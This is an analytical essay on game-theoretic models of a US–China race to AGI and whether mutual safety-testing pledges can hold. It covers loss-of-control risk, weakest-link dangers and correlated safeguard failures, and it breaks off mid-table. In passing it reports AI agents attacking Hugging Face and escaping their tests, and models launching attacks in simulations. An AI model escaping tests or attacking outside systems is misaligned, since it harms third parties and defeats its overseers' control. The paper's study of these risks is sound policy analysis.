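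Even a winning state that kept control of its system might not like the result. The few people in charge of the system would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that American democracy would survive this.

In the RAND model's terms, anyone who believes that A is vastly larger than B should also believe that c is large. Abraham and colleagues leave this connection out of their model but mention it as a possible extension.

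The argument is stronger on how bad a loss of control would be than on how likely it would be. Advocates of racing usually have in mind a system far more general than, for example, a near-perfect missile defence designed with AI, which might also give a decisive advantage with much less danger to its owner. Katzke and Futerman expect the more general system to act autonomously. They explicitly take no position on the probability of losing control, claiming only that their opponents' assumptions raise it.

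The danger also has to grow faster than the gain from cheating. If g and c both double, the required trust stays the same. The argument does not show that the danger would grow faster.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game. In their numerical example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Judging by the text, their table swaps these last two numbers.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than about an 11 percent chance that its rival will do the same. This fits their claim that verification "could be far from perfect and still enable cooperation".

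In a much less encouraging example from the same paper, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and believes there is a 10 percent chance of losing control. If it stops, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will go ahead, which would bring either a loss of control or Chinese domination. Katzke and Futerman assume that the United States regards these outcomes as equally bad, so it builds. Stopping would be safer only if the United States were more than 90 percent sure that China would stop too. It needs that much trust because a government that cares only about survival may see little difference between extinction and defeat.

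### Can the models survive bad guesses?

Nobody knows c or g, so a modeller can choose numbers that produce either game, and some published results depend heavily on such choices. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) arrives at a trust dilemma after raising the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, to reflect how cooperation and deterrence could reduce the dangers. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and finds that adding cumulative existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

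*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the opposite result. Its formula defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. The formula leaves out catastrophe, so slowing down for safety while the rival races can only make a state less secure. The paper justifies this by arguing that strategic defeat is an immediate risk, while a loss of control lies in the future. Some governments may well think this way, but the prisoner's dilemma then results from their priorities, and a government that gave more weight to the future might not face one.

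The RAND model's thresholds vary widely with its inputs. The table shows how likely a catastrophe would have to be before a state no longer gained by cheating on a complying rival. It compares the damage with the value of coming first instead of second, and varies how much cheating improves the state's chances of coming first.

| Damage from a catastrophe, compared with the value of coming first instead of second | Cheater comes first 55 percent of the time | Cheater comes first 75 percent of the time | Cheater comes first 95 percent of the time |
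|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 25% | 45% |
| 2.5 times as large | 2% | 10% | 18% |
| 10 times as large | 0.5% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| 100 times as large | 0.05% | 0.25% | 0.45% |

The thresholds run from 0.05 to 45 percent, so the model cannot show which game the United States and China are in. Expert opinion doesn't settle it either. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 percent. In surveys of more than 2,700 researchers, 38 to 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of extremely bad outcomes. The paper uses 15 percent in its own model. With the invented numbers used earlier, 5 percent gives a prisoner's dilemma and 15 percent gives an assurance game. The surveys also cover the danger of AI as a whole, so they don't measure how much of it comes from skipping the tests in a pledge.

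Cheating can raise a state's chance of coming first from 50 percent to at most 100 percent, so the gain can't exceed half the difference between A and B. If the expected loss from the danger is larger than that, a state does worse by cheating on a complying rival, however much speed it gains.

A state can also calculate the trust it needs without knowing exact payoffs, because that trust equals the threshold probability of catastrophe divided by the actual probability. The state needs to be 50 percent sure that its rival will keep the pledge if the danger is twice the threshold, and 10 percent sure if the danger is ten times the threshold. A government that thinks the danger is only slightly above the threshold should want very good verification, whatever it believes about the value of AGI.

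Governments could improve these numbers without knowing them. If they agreed to share more of the benefits of AGI, so that B rose from 20 to 60 in the example, g would fall from 20 to 10. The game would then become an assurance game at a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, and the trust required at a 15 percent chance would drop from two thirds to one third. Roussel and colleagues likewise found that a smaller advantage for the winner makes a mutual pause easier to sustain. Cheating might also speed a state up less than it expects. Abraham and colleagues note that minor accidents could stall a country that accelerates, and OpenAI had to postpone training runs after its agents attacked Hugging Face. If such delays used up the whole head start, g would be zero.

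However, a pledge is stable only if both governments believe the danger is high enough. If Washington put the chance of catastrophe at 15 percent and Beijing at 5 percent, Beijing would cheat. If Washington knew Beijing's estimate, it would then do better to cheat too.

The state that is behind may also be harder to restrain, which the RAND model does not capture because it treats the two countries as equals. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, countries either pause or race towards superintelligence, and one may start ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both paused, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about the technology. By their formulas, the leader would pause even if the other country raced, once a catastrophe was about 1.4 times as bad as a safe victory is good. The country behind would keep racing until that ratio reached about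 3.6.

Whether mutual cheating is always stable depends on who creates the danger. In the RAND model, a single cheater endangers both countries even if the complying state reaches AGI first. Roussel and colleagues assume instead that the danger comes only from the winner's system, so a state that pauses while its rival races still has some chance of winning safely. For two equal countries under the same conditions, a state no longer gains by cheating on a pausing rival once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Once it is about 8.9 times as bad, pausing is better even if the rival races. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found a similar pattern for two firms racing over time, where the only stable strategy is racing when risk is low and pacing when it is high.

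So extreme danger could in principle persuade a state to comply alone. But in the model of Roussel and colleagues, the race ends when one country succeeds, and they acknowledge that in reality the loser might still build its own system. If that system could get out of control, the complying state would remain exposed even after winning, which would put it closer to its position in the RAND model.

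## How much does the complying state lose, and would cheating too have saved it?

In the example where cheating creates a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that would lower each country's payoff by 200, a state's expected payoff falls from 60 to 10 if it keeps its pledge while its rival cheats. The risk of catastrophe accounts for 30 of the 50 lost. The other 20 is positional loss, from the state's smaller chance of reaching AGI first.

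If the complying state had cheated too, it would have got 30, which is 20 more than it got by complying. So 20 of the 50 it lost was due to complying, and it would have lost the other 30 either way.

This division rests on the RAND model's assumption that one careless country creates all the danger and a second adds none. Abraham and colleagues mention that the game would change if two accelerating countries made a catastrophe more likely than one does. The change depends on how the dangers from two AI systems combine.

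### The lowest dyke

The economist Jack Hirshleifer worked out the underlying problem in 1983, in an article on public goods, which benefit a whole community once somebody provides them. Economists had usually assumed that different people's contributions add up. Hirshleifer pointed out that sometimes only the smallest one counts. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, retells his example of a low-lying island whose inhabitants each build a dyke along their own stretch of coast. A rising sea pours over the lowest dyke and floods everyone. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to the article, gives the rule as

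X = min xᵢ,

where xᵢ is the height of person i's dyke and X is the protection that everybody gets.

An islander gains nothing by building his dyke higher than his neighbours' lowest one. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* contrasts this with a city wall whose strength depends on everyone's total effort. One person's effort can replace another's there, so whoever gains most from the wall relative to the burden of working on it does all the building while the others free-ride. Nobody can free-ride on the island, because an islander who builds too low floods his own land. Hirshleifer therefore expected people to provide weakest-link goods more reliably than goods that depend on total effort, and *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found the same in experiments.

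On the island, a low dyke only saves its owner some work, but in an AI race, a state that skips safety tests may also win. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, adds this kind of competition to a weakest-link danger. Each player decides how tightly to restrict a new technology. Loosening the restrictions makes the technology more competitive, but loosening them past some unknown threshold destroys all the players. Only the loosest player's choice affects the chance of crossing that threshold, so a player who is more careful than a rival can loosen up and improve its odds of winning without adding any danger. In every stable outcome, all players are equally careless, and the player keenest to win determines how careless they can be. The outcome in which everyone is totally reckless is always stable.

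Polborn's formula gives high risks even when players fear a catastrophe far more than they want to win. Suppose there are two players, winning is a tenth as good as a catastrophe is bad, and the danger rises steadily as restrictions loosen. If having technology 10 percent less restricted than its rival's gives a player a 57 percent chance of winning, even the safest stable outcome carries about a 7 percent chance of catastrophe. If it gives the player a 95 percent chance of winning, the chance of catastrophe is about 42 percent.

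The weakest-link case fits AI if the danger comes from a fact that is the same in both countries. Polborn compares AI to the atomic bomb, which some physicists in the 1940s feared might ignite the atmosphere. The physics was the same in Germany and the United States, so if one country's bomb was safe, an equally powerful bomb built by the other was too. Perhaps all AI systems trained by current methods likewise escape control once they are capable enough. If the danger works this way, either both countries' untested systems are dangerous or neither is, and one dangerous system is enough to cause a catastrophe.

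Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar rule from a different assumption. In their model, the danger depends on how far the most advanced system is ahead of safety research, so a careless firm that trails the leader adds no danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also suggests that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome for everyone.

### Two separate accidents

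Now suppose each untested system independently has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If both states cheat, the chance that both systems stay under control is 0.85 × 0.85, or 72.25 percent. The chance of a catastrophe is therefore 27.75 percent, and each state's expected loss from it is 55.5.

A state that matches a cheating rival then gets 60 − 55.5, or 4.5, while a state that complies gets 10. Compliance is now the better choice by 5.5, even against a cheater. The complying state still suffers a positional loss of 20, but cheating to avoid that loss would have added 25.5 to the danger it already faced.

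This case is close to Hirshleifer's summed goods because each party's care improves safety whatever the other does, although the chances of safety multiply instead of adding up. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) uses this as the standard assumption in a model of AI competition. The assumption fits if disasters come from mistakes in particular laboratories, such as a badly isolated test or an unread alarm. The accidents of summer 2026 were partly of this kind, since the configuration mistake behind Anthropic's incidents did not affect whether OpenAI's agents would escape their tests.

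Complying is not always the better choice, even when each company's cheating creates a separate danger. In *Safety and performance with competing managers*, two AI companies can each take a risk that triples their own payoff from 1 to 3 but creates an independent one-in-two chance that everybody gets nothing. A company that stays careful while its rival takes the risk expects 0.5, compared with 0.75 if it takes the risk too, because tripling the payoff more than makes up for halving the chance of getting it. If the risk had less than doubled the payoff, staying careful would have been better whatever the rival did.

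In the running example, complying with the pledge is better even against a cheater when each system's danger is between about 11 and 89 percent. Above that range, the rival's system alone is so likely to cause a catastrophe that the state's own care makes little difference.

A state in this position cannot credibly threaten to answer cheating with cheating, because cheating would hurt it more than complying. A rival that expects little harm from its own untested system may take advantage of that.

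### When only the winner's system is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) assumes, as Roussel and colleagues do, that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. In its model, each team's score is its capability minus its safety precautions. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, and that team's precautions alone determine how likely a disaster is.

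Under this assumption, a lone cheater in the running example creates less danger because it wins only 75 percent of the time. The chance of catastrophe is 0.75 × 15, or 11.25 percent, which lowers each state's payoff by 22.5. The complying state gets 17.5. If it had cheated too, the winner's system would certainly have been untested, and each state would have got 30. The complying state therefore loses 12.5 by complying. This loss is smaller than in the weakest-link case because a complying state that wins the race anyway removes the danger altogether.

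The pledge is nevertheless harder to keep. A lone cheater now gets 57.5, only slightly less than the 60 it would get from mutual compliance, and the required trust rises from 67 to 83 percent.

This case applies only if the first system is powerful enough to stop every later system from doing harm, or if its owner can prevent anyone else from building one. Armstrong and colleagues do assume a very powerful first AI.

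The table compares the three cases for a state whose rival is cheating. The last column gives how dangerous each untested system must be for complying to become better than cheating as well.

| How the dangers combine | Payoff from complying | Payoff from cheating too | Cost of complying | Complying is better if the danger is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | 10 | 30 | 20 | Never |
| Two independent dangers | 10 | 4.5 | None (it saves 5.5) | About 11 to 89 percent |
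| Only the winner's system | 17.5 | 30 | 12.5 | Above 40 percent |

The positional loss is 20 in all three cases, but governments may differ greatly in how much they mind it. Armstrong and colleagues measure this with a number they call enmity, which is 0 if a team doesn't mind who succeeds and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. They consider a race between two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, where skill can matter as much as skipping precautions. Each team takes enough risk to make a disaster 50 percent likely if enmity is 1, but both take full precautions if it is 0.5.

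### Would both systems fail together?

The weakest-link case and the independent case are extremes. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes 2007) studies "weaker-link" goods, where the smallest contribution matters most but the others also matter. AI danger could easily be like this, with some causes common to both countries and others specific to one laboratory.

Whether the complying state should cheat too then depends on how likely its own system, if untested, would be to get out of control when its rival's does. At a 15 percent danger, matching the cheater is worth 20 in position. Complying is still better if the state's own cheating would add more than 10 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, which it would if the chance of both systems failing together is below 5 percent. The state should therefore keep complying if there is less than a one-in-three chance that its own system would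 fail when its rival's does.

That condition is hard to meet for systems built by similar methods. Models from several companies launched attacks in AISI's simulations, so the tendency didn't come from one company's mistake. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) notes that safety-relevant properties of AI systems can be correlated even if their developers never coordinate. It also notes that if avoiding failure takes real caution, some failure becomes more likely as the number of developers grows, which is the reasoning behind the independent case. If one country had copied or stolen the other's model, the two systems would probably share most of their faults.

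Safeguards can fail together too. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together only once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if they all have the same weakness. Such a shared weakness means that a single developer gains no protection from the extra techniques, and that a state whose rival is already cheating gains none from its own restraint.

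At a danger of 15 percent, then, a complying state would probably have done better by cheating too, though by less than 20. At 30 percent, complying is better unless the chance that the state's own system would also fail, given that the rival's fails, is above two thirds. Differences in how the two countries isolate and monitor their systems could plausibly keep that chance below two thirds.

### The cost of believing the pledge

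A complying state can lose more than calculated above if it also stops watching for cheating. In the weakest-link case, a state that discovers the cheating in time can speed up too and recover its positional loss of 20. Suppose the state cuts back on intelligence work because it trusts its rival, and its chance of discovering cheating in time falls from 60 to 20 percent. If the rival then cheats, the state's expected loss is 8 higher than it would have been without the cut.

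The cheater's lead also grows the longer its cheating goes undiscovered. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that can't see each other's internal models until they are deployed. If firms doing safety research develop at half speed, a rival that secretly runs at full speed for a year before anyone notices gains a lead equal to six months of full-speed work. In their model, when the danger is moderate, mutual restraint survives only if cheating is discovered soon enough.

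Trust can also lead a state to neglect its defences. Brooks objects to Hirshleifer's island story because an islander can build a dyke around all of his own land instead of depending on his neighbour. On a square island divided down the middle between two owners, each would have to build three sides' worth of dyke instead of two, which costs half as much again but protects him whatever the neighbour does. A state could similarly keep spare copies of hospital and banking records offline, harden its power grid against intrusion, and plan in advance how to cut off infected data centres. None of this would help much against a system that no state can stop, but it could limit the damage from a less capable one.

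Suppose such defences lower a government's payoff by 1.5 and reduce the harm from a catastrophe that starts abroad from 200 to 150. If the rival cheats, they reduce expected harm by 7.5, so they are worthwhile if the chance of cheating is above 20 percent. A government that is 75 percent sure its rival will comply therefore adopts them, while one that is 95 percent sure does not. If the rival then cheats, the government with defences gets 16 and the one without them gets 10.

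The difference of 6 comes from the trusting government's mistaken belief about its rival, not from compliance, since both governments kept the pledge. A state that had signed nothing could make the same mistake if it assumed that its rival's laboratories were careful. A promise to test one's own AI systems doesn't forbid spying on a rival or preparing for an emergency.

A critic could fairly answer that these pledges encourage complacency, because officials who have just announced a successful agreement may find it awkward to ask for money to prepare for its failure. But a government can avoid that complacency and still carry out every test it promised.

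Suspicion can also do harm. Trager (2024) warns in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* that a state that overestimates its rival's technology may invest too much in capability and so increase the risk.

Defences also affect the temptation to cheat. If they work only against systems that get in from abroad, they make complying safer but leave the state's own untested system just as dangerous to it. In the weakest-link example, the required trust then falls from 67 to 56 percent. If they work equally well against the state's own system, they also reduce the harm it expects from cheating, and the required trust rises to 89 percent instead.

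### Is it any comfort that the cheater suffers too?

On one reading of these numbers, a safety pledge is safer to keep than a limit on ordinary weapons. A lone cheater in the example would gain 20 without the shared danger but loses 10 with it, so a rival that understands this and trusts the other state has no reason to cheat.

Fudenberg and Koh show how a careful party can benefit from its rival's self-interest. In their model, if one firm pauses, the other can wait for safety research to catch up, and it has a selfish reason to do so because a disaster would end both firms' profits. The first firm is therefore guaranteed a minimum payoff even if it pauses alone. Under some conditions, this also caps how likely a disaster can be in any stable outcome.

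On the opposite reading, the complying state suffers twice when its rival breaks an AI pledge. It loses position, as it would if the rival broke an ordinary arms limit, and it also faces a possible catastrophe. Its payoff falls by 50, compared with 20 under the arms limit. *Safety and performance with competing managers* describes the careful party as facing more danger "without even getting the extra payoff". Tan (2025) makes a related argument in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In most technology races, a firm that holds back can at least let its rivals make the expensive mistakes, but this doesn't protect it if a rival's mistake ruins everyone.

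The cheater's own losses do not compensate the complying state. In Varian's analysis of weakest-link systems, both parties can have reason to take proper care if whoever falls below an agreed standard must pay for the other's losses. That payment would also compensate the victim. But no court could impose it on the United States or China, and a severe enough catastrophe might leave nothing to pay with.

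The first reading is about how often a rival will cheat and the second is about how much harm its cheating does, so the two can be combined. The complying state loses 50 when a rival breaches the AI pledge and 20 when it breaches the arms limit. The shared danger therefore leaves the complying state better off only if it prevents more than 60 percent of the breaches that would otherwise occur. If a rival would break an arms limit half the time, it would have to break the AI pledge less than 20 percent of the time.

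That comparison understates the pledge's value a little, because untested AI, unlike an ordinary weapon, would carry a shared catastrophe risk even without a pledge. Without one, both countries would probably skip the tests, and in the weakest-link case each would get 30. Signing and complying is better than that if the rival is at least 40 percent likely to comply. If only the winner's system is dangerous, 29 percent is enough. If the dangers are independent, signing and complying is better however likely the rival is to cheat. The second reading is right that a breach hurts the complying state twice, but much of that harm would have happened without a pledge.

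A state may therefore have good reason to want a pledge and still not keep it. In the weakest-link case, a government that is 50 percent sure its rival will comply expects a payoff of 30 from an open race, 35 from signing and complying, and 40 from signing and cheating.

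## Does the danger still restrain a state once a race has begun?

In the RAND model, each country chooses once whether to comply or cheat, and fear of a catastrophe can lead both to comply. Tan considers a later moment, when AGI is nearly ready and each country must either deploy its system or risk coming second. He concludes that the size of the catastrophe then makes no difference to the decision. Fudenberg and Koh model rivals that can watch each other and slow down, and find that a large enough danger can keep both at a safe speed. Their result differs from Tan's because they make different assumptions about what a state achieves by waiting.

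### How the catastrophe cancels out

In Tan's model, two countries can each deploy an AGI worth V. The first to do so pays a cost I, and its system is safe with probability π. If the system is safe, the second country gets a share S of the value and the first keeps the rest. If it is unsafe, both countries suffer a catastrophe of size D. The first country's expected payoff is

L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

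and the second country's is

F = SπV − (1 − π)D.

Both payoffs contain the term (1 − π)D, because the catastrophe reaches the second country too. A country deciding whether to go first or come second subtracts one payoff from the other, and the catastrophe drops out. Going first is better once V exceeds

I/((1 − 2S)π).

Suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), deploying costs 10, and the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe. The threshold is then 12.5, however bad the catastrophe would be. But the severity of the catastrophe does affect the break-even value, at which the first country's expected payoff is zero.

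| | Catastrophe costs each country 100 | Catastrophe costs each country 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of AGI above which going first beats coming second | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Break-even value | 37.5 | 112.5 |
| Payoff from going first, if AGI is worth 30 | −6 | −66 |
| Payoff from coming second, if AGI is worth 30 | −20 | −80 |

If AGI is worth 30, a country expects to lose by deploying it, but it expects to lose 14 more by letting its rival deploy instead. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens this range without making anybody more cautious. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) similarly find that companies race once the market passes a critical size, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

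The same cancellation occurs in one part of the RAND model, where a state facing a cheater gains 20 by cheating too, no matter how bad the catastrophe would be. Tan claims that every state is in this position once the race has begun, because it can assume its rival will accelerate.

Tan contrasts this with the Cold War. A country that refrained from a nuclear first strike could expect the peace to continue, so the catastrophe counted only against striking. With the same numbers, a successful first strike would have to be worth more than 37.5 or 112.5, depending on the size of the catastrophe, to justify the attack. In his AGI race, a state cannot avoid the catastrophe by holding back. The Lowy Institute published a version of the argument about Washington and Beijing that describes the risk of extinction as a "cost of doing business".

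Tan therefore doubts that a limited disaster would slow the race. It might convince both governments that D is larger than they thought, but D cancels out of the decision whether to race. He would instead guarantee the second country a share of AGI's value. A 40 percent share would eliminate the suicide region in the example with a catastrophe of 100. With a catastrophe of 400, the share would have to be about 47 percent.

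In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) study a promise of this kind among companies, under which the winner gives away part of its profits. They find that companies are more often willing to join when the competition is more dangerous. They also note that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. Making a state with a decisive military lead share its winnings would be harder still.

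### When a state thinks its own system is safer

The catastrophe cancels exactly only if both countries' systems are equally safe. A state that trusts its own system more has an extra reason to go first, because it expects to reduce the chance of catastrophe by doing so. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". If the winner takes everything, the threshold for deploying becomes

(I − D(π_self − π_rival))/π_self,

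where π_self is the state's estimate of its own chance of building a safe system and π_rival is its estimate of the rival's.

Suppose a state thinks its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 75 percent chance. If the loss from a catastrophe would be 100, the threshold falls from 12.5 to 6.25. If the loss would be 400, the threshold is below zero, so the state would rather deploy a worthless system than let its rival go first. Greater fear of a catastrophe therefore makes the state hurry more. Both states can reason this way at once, although at least one of them must be wrong about whose system is safer. Tan finds the same reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. He adds that a limited disaster might speed up such a race.

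The premium depends on the first deployment keeping the rival's system out of use. If the rival deploys a month later anyway, the state has rushed its own system without preventing the rival's deployment. A government that wants to avert catastrophe by winning the race therefore has to be confident that it could also stop everyone else from deploying.

### Rivals who can slow down together

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two profit-maximising firms develop AI over time instead of making a single decision. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1, sees what the other is doing, and can pause and start again. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

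Safety research meanwhile advances at a constant speed g, also between 0 and 1. (In the RAND model, g stood for the gain from cheating.) The level it has reached is the safety threshold, and AI at or below that level carries no danger. If the more advanced firm goes above the threshold, a disaster can strike at any moment and end both firms' profits for good. The hazard is the rate at which disasters strike. A constant hazard of 0.9 per year means a 59 percent chance of disaster within a year. The hazard may grow as the firm gets further above the threshold, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as an effective hazard, the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold worth the same as it is under the actual hazard.

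A firm's own progress raises its profits at a proportional rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms profit when they advance together. They can race at speed 1 or pace, staying on the threshold at speed g. Several heads of AI companies called for pacing in September 2026.

If both firms race instead of pacing, each moves faster by 1 − g, and their profits grow faster by

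(1 − g)(α − β).

When the effective hazard is below this cutoff, racing is worth more to the firms than pacing, even though racing may destroy their business, and permanent pacing is not stable.

The second cutoff concerns a leader whose rival will race whatever happens. If the leader slows down to the speed of safety research, its profits grow more slowly by

(1 − g)α.

The rival's speed doesn't change, so β has no effect. By slowing down, the leader avoids the danger for as long as it stays ahead. When the effective hazard is above this second cutoff, the leader is better off slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so a permanent race is no longer stable and only pacing is. Between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both stable.

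Fudenberg and Koh give an example with α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1.0. The effective hazard is 0.9, which lies between them, so the firms could end up either pacing or racing. For each unit of profit a firm earns at the start, it gets 0.40 if both pace forever and about 0.345 if both race forever, so both would gain by pacing. But if a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, it gets only about 0.340, so it races if it expects its rival to race. This is again an assurance game, and its outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

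Faster safety research makes pacing more attractive because the firms give up less speed. If the hazard were a constant 0.9 above the threshold, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 would lower the cutoffs to 0.4 and 0.8, and racing would no longer be stable. A government that cannot change its rival's intentions could still improve the odds by paying for safety research, if both sides can use the results.

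However, the danger can stop restraining firms once their AI systems are above the threshold. Even if the firms pause, those systems remain dangerous until safety research catches up. With a constant hazard of 0.9, two firms that are level would pause only if that took less than about six weeks. If it took longer, they would do better to race and collect profits while they last.

That figure assumes extremely impatient firms, which value a profit a year away at only 5 percent of the same profit today. With half the discount rate, they would wait a little over three months. The numbers are only illustrative, but the pattern matters for a pledge because the danger that would keep two careful states below the threshold may not be enough to bring two reckless ones back to it.

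### What a state achieves by waiting

Tan's model also assumes that a system becomes more likely to be safe the longer safety research continues. By his formula, if the research so far has given a system an 80 percent chance of being safe, doubling the research time would raise the chance to 96 percent. This benefit does not affect his result, because he compares deploying now with letting the rival deploy an equally dangerous system now.

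Suppose instead that the rival may wait too. If both countries wait until their systems are 96 percent likely to be safe, each has an even chance of deploying first. With an AGI worth 30 and a loss of 100 from a catastrophe, mutual waiting gives each country 5.4, compared with −6 for deploying now. If the loss is 400, mutual waiting gives −6.6 and deploying now gives −66. The size of the loss now affects the choice because waiting makes a catastrophe less likely. With a loss of 100, a state should wait if it is at least 55 percent sure that its rival will wait as well, and with a loss of 400 that threshold falls to 19 percent.

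Tan could reply that mutual waiting would unravel. Just before the agreed date, a state that deploys a day early gives up almost no safety and is certain to go first. That is worth 14.8 instead of 5.4 if the catastrophe would be a loss of 100. The rival can foresee this and plan to deploy two days early, and the same reasoning repeats back to the present. Tan builds on a long line of economic research on races that unravel in this way.

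The unravelling happens only if a single deployment decides the race before anyone can respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's basic model, no single step is decisive. A firm that speeds up for a day gains a day's lead, but its rival sees this and speeds up too. A state that expects this response has much less to gain by moving first.

Both models could therefore be right about different stages of the same race. While AGI is still some way off, extra time makes the eventual system safer and a state gains little by breaking its pledge early, so the danger can restrain both sides. Near the end, one deployment might decide the race, and the danger might then restrain neither side. Tan expects something like this under good monitoring. A state that can confirm its rival is years from AGI has time for safety work, but as the rival gets close, a state that is behind may deploy an unsafe system to avoid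 losing. That last stage may never come if AI doesn't give its first owner a decisive lead.

### Leaders, laggards and what they know

Two earlier models help show which states are likely to hold back. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) also lets states wait and learn. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of a technology it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Its knowledge may improve from one period to the next, and a state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without any danger. A disaster is worse for both states than losing the race.

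The danger restrains some states in a race but not others. A state that is far behind may give up, because even a reckless gamble would probably fail. States that are level can each hope to win with a technology they understand. The dangerous state is one that is behind but capable and badly wants to win, because cutting corners may be its only chance. If the rivals are hostile enough, the risk of disaster falls when this state catches up. If they are only moderately hostile, it holds back until it has caught up, so a close race is riskier.

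Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, find the temptation to race strongest when the two countries are nearly level. In their model, racing is equally risky whoever does it, whereas in Stafford and colleagues' model, a laggard that catches up also learns to deploy the same capability more safely. Whether it is dangerous for China to catch up with the United States, or the reverse, depends partly on whether technical progress also brings better control.

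Sharing the danger can also make the leader less patient. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a leader that fears a reckless laggard may deploy early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. This motive disappears when they change the model so that a disaster harms only the state that causes it. In Tan's account, exposure to a rival's mistakes similarly hurries the state that trusts its own system more.

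Partial progress on safety can also backfire. In one of the paper's examples, hostility is low and the states start one step apart. If deploying the most powerful version carries more than about a 20 percent chance of disaster, both states refrain from deploying at first. Below about 17 percent, both deploy the most powerful version they can. Research that cut the danger from 21 to 16 percent could therefore increase the chance of a disaster. This is a reason for caution about the plan for Washington and Beijing to share testing methods. It is a weak reason if the two are so hostile that they would deploy anyway, because safer technology would then reduce the chance of disaster.

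In the older model by Armstrong and colleagues, published in a journal in 2016, each team chooses its precautions once and can't wait or respond to its rivals. The danger still counts against cutting precautions, because a team that cuts them to win makes a disaster more likely than if it had let its rival win.

Suppose both teams know that one is ahead by 0.3, on a scale where taking full precautions sets a team back by 1, and that each considers losing half as bad as a disaster. The leader can take precautions that make its system 60 percent likely to be safe without giving the other team a reason to overtake it. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own chance of safety to just below 30 percent. It values a safe win by the leader half as much as a safe win of its own, so a 60 percent chance of the first is worth as much to it as a 30 percent chance of the second, and it gains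 nothing by cutting corners. If both teams considered losing as bad as a disaster, the leader would have to cut its own chance of safety to 30 percent to stay ahead. Fear of disaster restrains the second team in both cases, but when losing seems worse to it, the leader has to give up more safety before that happens.

In this model, knowing less about capabilities can make disaster less likely. In the earlier example, two teams that know neither their own capability nor their rival's take full precautions, because losing is only half as bad as a disaster. The chance of disaster rises from zero to 56 percent if each team learns only its own capability, and to 42 percent if each learns both. Trager and his co-authors, who study military technology, likewise find that public information is usually less risky than private information. Two states may discover that they are far apart in capability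 and compete less, or that they are close and drop their precautions.

Fudenberg and Koh, by contrast, find that it helps if each side can see the other's progress, because each can then respond to a breach. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, nobody can respond, and each team can only use the information to work out how much safety it must give up to win. To take account of both findings, inspectors could confirm that a state has done the tests it pledged but not publish how capable its systems are. That would work only if a state can prove it did the tests without revealing its capabilities, which may be difficult when the tests themselves measure capability.

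### When the breach is secret

A state that secretly skips its safety tests has reason to think its system is less safe than that of a rival that runs them. In the example where the winner takes everything, suppose the cheating state gives its own system a 60 percent chance of being safe and its rival's an 80 percent chance. The saviour premium then works in reverse. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100, Tan's formula implies that the state would prefer to go first only if AGI were worth more than 50. With a loss of 400, AGI would have to be worth more than 150. The danger restrains this state because it can avoid some of the risk by letting the safer system go first.

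That restraint works only if the cheating state believes that the tests improve safety and that its rival ran them. A government that skipped the tests because it thought them useless would not think its rival's AI was any safer than its own, and neither would one that assumed its rival was cheating too. In either case, the threshold would no longer depend on the size of the catastrophe.

The complying state has the opposite incentive if it learns of the breach. It now has a safer system than its rival and a strong reason to deploy it first. If AGI is worth 30 and a catastrophe is worth -100, it would even deploy a system with a 54 percent chance of being safe rather than let the cheater deploy one with a 60 percent chance. Discovering the breach could therefore lead the complying state to abandon its own remaining tests.

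Fudenberg and Koh's analysis of hidden development is more encouraging. A firm's internal models stay hidden only until it deploys them, so racing in secret benefits the firm only if the resulting lead outweighs the danger that follows.

The table applies their formulas to the example above, measuring time in years and assuming a constant hazard everywhere above the safety threshold.

| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Chance of disaster within a year | Stable outcomes when firms can see each other's progress | Longest secrecy at which pacing survives |
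|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 33% | Racing only | None |
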